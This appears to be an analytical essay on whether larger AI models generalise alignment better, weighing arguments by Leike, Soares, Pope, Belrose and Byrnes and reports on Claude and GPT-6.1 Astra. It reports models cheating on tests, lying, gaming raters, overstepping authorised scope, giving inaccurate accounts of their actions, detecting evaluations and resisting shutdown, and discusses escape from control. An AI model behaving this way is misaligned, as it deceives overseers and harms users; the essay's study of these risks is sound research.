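*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* says that many people intuitively make nearly the same inference, and then rejects it. Published arguments for optimism usually rest on something else. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* lists five reasons that Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave in December 2022. He argued that AI had developed in ways that favored alignment, and that researchers only had to align a system that could then make more progress on the problem than they could. He also argued that judging work is easier than producing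 it, that researchers could measure progress and improve step by step, and that language models would become smart enough to help with the research.

None of these reasons depends on larger models generalizing better. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike also pointed out that people preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3, which shows how much a training method can achieve without a large model.

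Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope came closer to the hopeful inference in "AI is easy to control", an essay in which they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized it in "Quick takes on 'AI is easy to control'". Pope replied in the comments that human values are easy for a network to learn and to use in its decisions, so as learning capacity grows, an AI should become aligned before it becomes able to destroy civilization.

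In effect, Pope claims that there are two thresholds and the one for values comes first. But the instruction-tuning threshold moved when the training recipe changed, and Pope's two thresholds may not move together, so their order could depend on the recipe.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) claims that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Models are still sometimes dishonest, and they still exploit flaws in how developers score them and give way to deliberate attacks.

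### Whether larger models learn the intended rule

Few people would dispute the first premise, but developers could try to make it matter less. Leike originally planned to avoid relying on generalization to new kinds of situations. People would check a small random sample of everything the model did, and developers would keep training it on the kinds of tasks it was used for.

However, random checks can easily miss rare failures. If a model oversteps its authority in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a check of 500 random tasks has a 61% chance of finding no case (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

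The instruction-tuning results partly support the second premise. Size helped within FLAN, and it helped Qwen3.5 models follow conflicting instructions. But T0 improved with only 3 billion parameters, and larger Flan-T5 models lost as much performance from new wordings as smaller ones did.

A more basic problem is that a training sample can fit several general rules. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so the rules "get the coin" and "go to the end" both earned full reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

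More learning ability does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose that raters approve true answers to 990 of 1,000 training questions but hold false beliefs about the other ten (invented figures). A model that always gives true answers earns 990 points, and one that gives the answers the raters believe earns 1,000. A small model that can't predict the raters' mistakes can't get the extra ten points, but a larger model that can predict them can. Leike describes the same weakness in preference training, which rewards answers that sound true to the people judging them.

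One reply is that language models already know a lot about people before alignment training begins. Leike calls this one of his main reasons for optimism, since developers can describe what they want in ordinary words. A game-playing agent trained from scratch has no concept of what its designers intended. But a language model also knows what pleases a rater, so pretraining makes two rules available: do what the developers intend, or please the rater. Developers can separate these rules with examples where the two give different answers, as long as they can recognize such examples.

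Better generalization can also extend to lessons developers did not intend to teach, as in emergent misalignment. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, writes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of the company's model Claude that was just as smart. If larger models generalize more widely, the benefit depends on what the training data rewards.

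### Doing a task on request and acting well unasked

In nearly all the experiments behind the size thresholds, researchers tell the model what to do. But a model often has to behave well without being asked to. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the model finds a colleague's password that would speed up the work. If a test asked whether it should use the password, the model might correctly answer no. That would show only that it knows the rule, and it might still use the password during the repair, when nobody has asked.

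Soares raises a similar objection to Belrose and Pope's claim that values are easy to learn. He agrees that an AI will be able to work out what people want but denies that it will care by default. Pope replies that Soares misread them, and that they meant an AI would easily come both to understand human values and to base its decisions on them.

The way language models work partly supports Pope's reply. A base model outputs the text it predicts, so predicting what a considerate assistant would write and writing it are the same operation. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, makes the related point that brains have separate mechanisms for expectations and desires, but language models have no clear distinction between the two.

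Byrnes adds that a model no longer outputs exactly what it predicts after preference training. He also thinks the most powerful future AI will work quite differently from language models, in which case most of the essay would not apply to it.

Leike's experience with OpenAI's models is evidence against assuming that values generalize the way tasks do. InstructGPT's instruction following carried over from English to other languages. ChatGPT learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, but users could get around this with jailbreaks, such as prompts asking it to play a role. Leike told AXRP that he did not know why one behavior had carried over and the other had not, and he doubted that anyone did.

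Part of the difference may come from how people found the failures. Users deliberately search for prompts that defeat refusals, whereas few people search for languages in which a model stops following instructions. Instruction following might also look fragile if people tried as hard to break it.

A commenter on *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* had the opposite impression. In their experience, preference training had spread helpfulness and harmlessness across domains at least as well as it spread abilities. They call this evidence anecdotal and still consider failures of alignment to generalize likely enough to monitor.

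In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), Byrnes says the two sides disagree about whether training has given an AI a robust motive to be obedient or helpful. Such a motive can guide the AI in a wide variety of new situations, but pessimists doubt that training has produced one. Good behavior on familiar tasks cannot settle this, because an AI with a different motive might behave just as well there.

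### Why capabilities might generalize further than values

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some AI system's abilities will eventually extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its alignment will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as counting apples and counting coins both depend on arithmetic, so an AI that learns them on some tasks can use them on others. But the same thinking serves almost any goal, so nothing pulls the AI as strongly toward the goals its developers wanted. Many goals also give it a reason to avoid being shut down. As it gets better at reasoning, it may find ways around habits its developers trained into it, such as allowing people to turn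 it off.

Soares bases this partly on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that spread our ancestors' genes, including hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not make spreading their genes their goal. They invented contraception and continued to enjoy good food.

Pope rejects this analogy because machine learning and evolution work through different causes, so results from one do not predict results from the other. He and Belrose also argue in their essay that training would remove a secret plan. According to the passage Byrnes quotes, the training algorithm would take apart the plan's circuitry and reuse it for something that improves performance.

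That protection may weaken as models grow. In the OLMo experiments by Huang and colleagues, ordinary text disturbed the neurons for a rare task much less in a larger model. If larger models preserve rarely used skills better, they might also preserve an unwanted tendency that training seldom triggers. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that all the side effects of greater size are good.

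Good scores on moral questions also do not reassure Soares, because he expects AI systems to improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. Rising scores are therefore consistent with both his view and the optimists'. He concedes that this makes his view hard to test in time, since he expects little further warning. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn.

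His argument is a good reason not to treat rising scores as proof of alignment, but it is weaker as a prediction because it depends heavily on one historical case. The instruction-tuning experiments can't show whether he is right, since they measured abilities and not goals. They do show that a model can succeed on the tasks it was trained on and still get worse at others, as FLAN's small models did.

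### How new the tests are

Held-out benchmarks are less novel than the situations that worry alignment researchers. FLAN's held-out tasks were not in the tuning data, but they consisted of short texts from public datasets with known answers. A model that works on its own may get new tools, find an opportunity its developers did not foresee, or produce work that nobody can check.

Soares expects the greatest difficulty when an AI first has a real chance to escape human control. Developers can simulate that chance, but the AI may be able to tell the simulation from reality. He compares them to physicists relying on Newtonian mechanics, which passed many tests but failed at very high energies. Physicists could correct their theory afterward, but a comparable mistake with a very powerful AI might be fatal.

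There is already some evidence that models notice when researchers are testing them. Leike reports that Anthropic found a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations. After Anthropic removed the dataset, the model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. He concludes that this awareness has only a minor effect on Anthropic's results, but does not extend that conclusion to other companies' models.

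Researchers can also simulate the move from problems people can check to problems they cannot. Leike described experiments at OpenAI that divided existing datasets into easy and hard problems, counting a problem as easy if a small model got it right. The researchers tried to improve a large model's accuracy on the whole dataset using the easy part. They could measure whether the training had generalized because they also had the answers to the hard problems, but this requirement limits the method to problems that people have solved.

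The best recent evidence of progress comes from what Leike calls automated auditing. One model puts the model under test into difficult scenarios designed to make it misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. Another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November.

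These results compare generations of models whose training also differed, so they don't isolate the effect of size. They may even be evidence against size as the main cause, since Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus 4 although Opus is Anthropic's higher tier (the company does not publish parameter counts). Greater ability had not always improved alignment before that. Leike recalls that Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and that OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot".

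Leike credits much of the improvement to simple interventions. To stop models from harming people in pursuit of a goal, Anthropic added targeted example responses, practice scenarios and reward model data. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, the behavior almost disappeared from the tests. This is strong evidence that targeted training works, but the training targeted the same behavior that the tests measured, so the result is more like a held-in score than a held-out one.

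Leike himself calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. He considers the problem unsolved for models whose work people can no longer follow.

### What a trial on small models permits

Alignment researchers often try a method on small models first because it is cheaper. Suppose a team tests a new training method at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and wants to know what it would do at 512 billion. The simplest forecast assumes that each doubling of size changes the gain by the same amount. There are three doublings from 1 to 8 billion and six more to 512 billion, so

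G(512) = G(8) + 2 × (G(8) − G(1)) = 3 × G(8) − 2 × G(1)

where the numbers in parentheses are billions of parameters. The table applies the formula to two invented results.

| Result | Gain at 1B | Gain at 8B | Forecast at 512B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at both sizes | −4 | −1 | +5 |
| Success at both sizes | +6 | +4 | 0 |

The method that did harm has the better forecast because its results were improving with size, but both forecasts are unreliable. If each measured gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, the forecast has a standard error of √(3² + 2²) × 1.5, or about 5.4 points. That covers only random error and assumes a linear trend.

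If the team sees harm, it can conclude only that this recipe lowers these scores in these two models, not that the method would harm a far larger model. A team that had tuned only FLAN's three smallest models would have seen harm every time, and might have abandoned a method that raised scores by about 15 points in the two largest. The team also can't assume that a larger model would benefit, because the recipe may be at fault, as T0's success suggests. Before blaming size, the team should vary the training data, the learning rate and the prompts at 8 billion parameters, which costs much less than training a larger model.

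If the trials succeed, the team can conclude that the method doesn't need a model larger than those tested. Success is weaker evidence that the method will remain safe at 512 billion parameters. A small model may behave well in a test only because it lacks the ability to misbehave, for example by breaking into a server or giving a convincing false account of its work. Trials on small models alone would also have missed the consistent effect of insecure code that Schreiber and Goldstein found in two very large ones.

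Testing intermediate sizes would help. In the harmful case, the straight-line forecast for 64 billion parameters is +2 points, with a standard error of about 3.4. The team could record this forecast, train several models of that size, and check whether it holds before scaling further. The team could also use more than one training recipe to test whether the sign depends on size or on the training.

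Soares expects the important change to be abrupt, so even a series of correct forecasts would not satisfy him. Leike expects the path from current models to an automated alignment researcher to be fairly continuous, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. How much the team can learn from its small models depends largely on which of the two men is right.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

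In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorized to do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

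The model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This case refutes the claim that every more capable model is also better aligned. It does not refute the weaker claim that more capable models are better aligned on average, because it compares only one model with its predecessor. Cases like this are also more likely to become public, since a company that cancels a planned release has to explain why, while nobody reports an internal test that a model passed as expected.

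The case shows even less about size. The press reports do not say how many parameters either model has, and a new version can differ in its training without being any larger. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also mentions that the UK AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulation. This comparison has the same limits, because those models also differ in more than size.

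Greater persistence could explain some of the increase in violations without any change in how the model treats limits. In a hypothetical example, an older model gives up on 40 of 100 difficult tasks and oversteps its authority in 6 of the remaining 60. A newer one gives up on 10 and oversteps in 9 of the remaining 90. Violations rise by half, but both models overstep in 10% of the tasks they continue. The newer model is still more dangerous for users. To find out whether size contributed, researchers would need to give models of different sizes the same training and compare how often they overstep on tasks they all continue.
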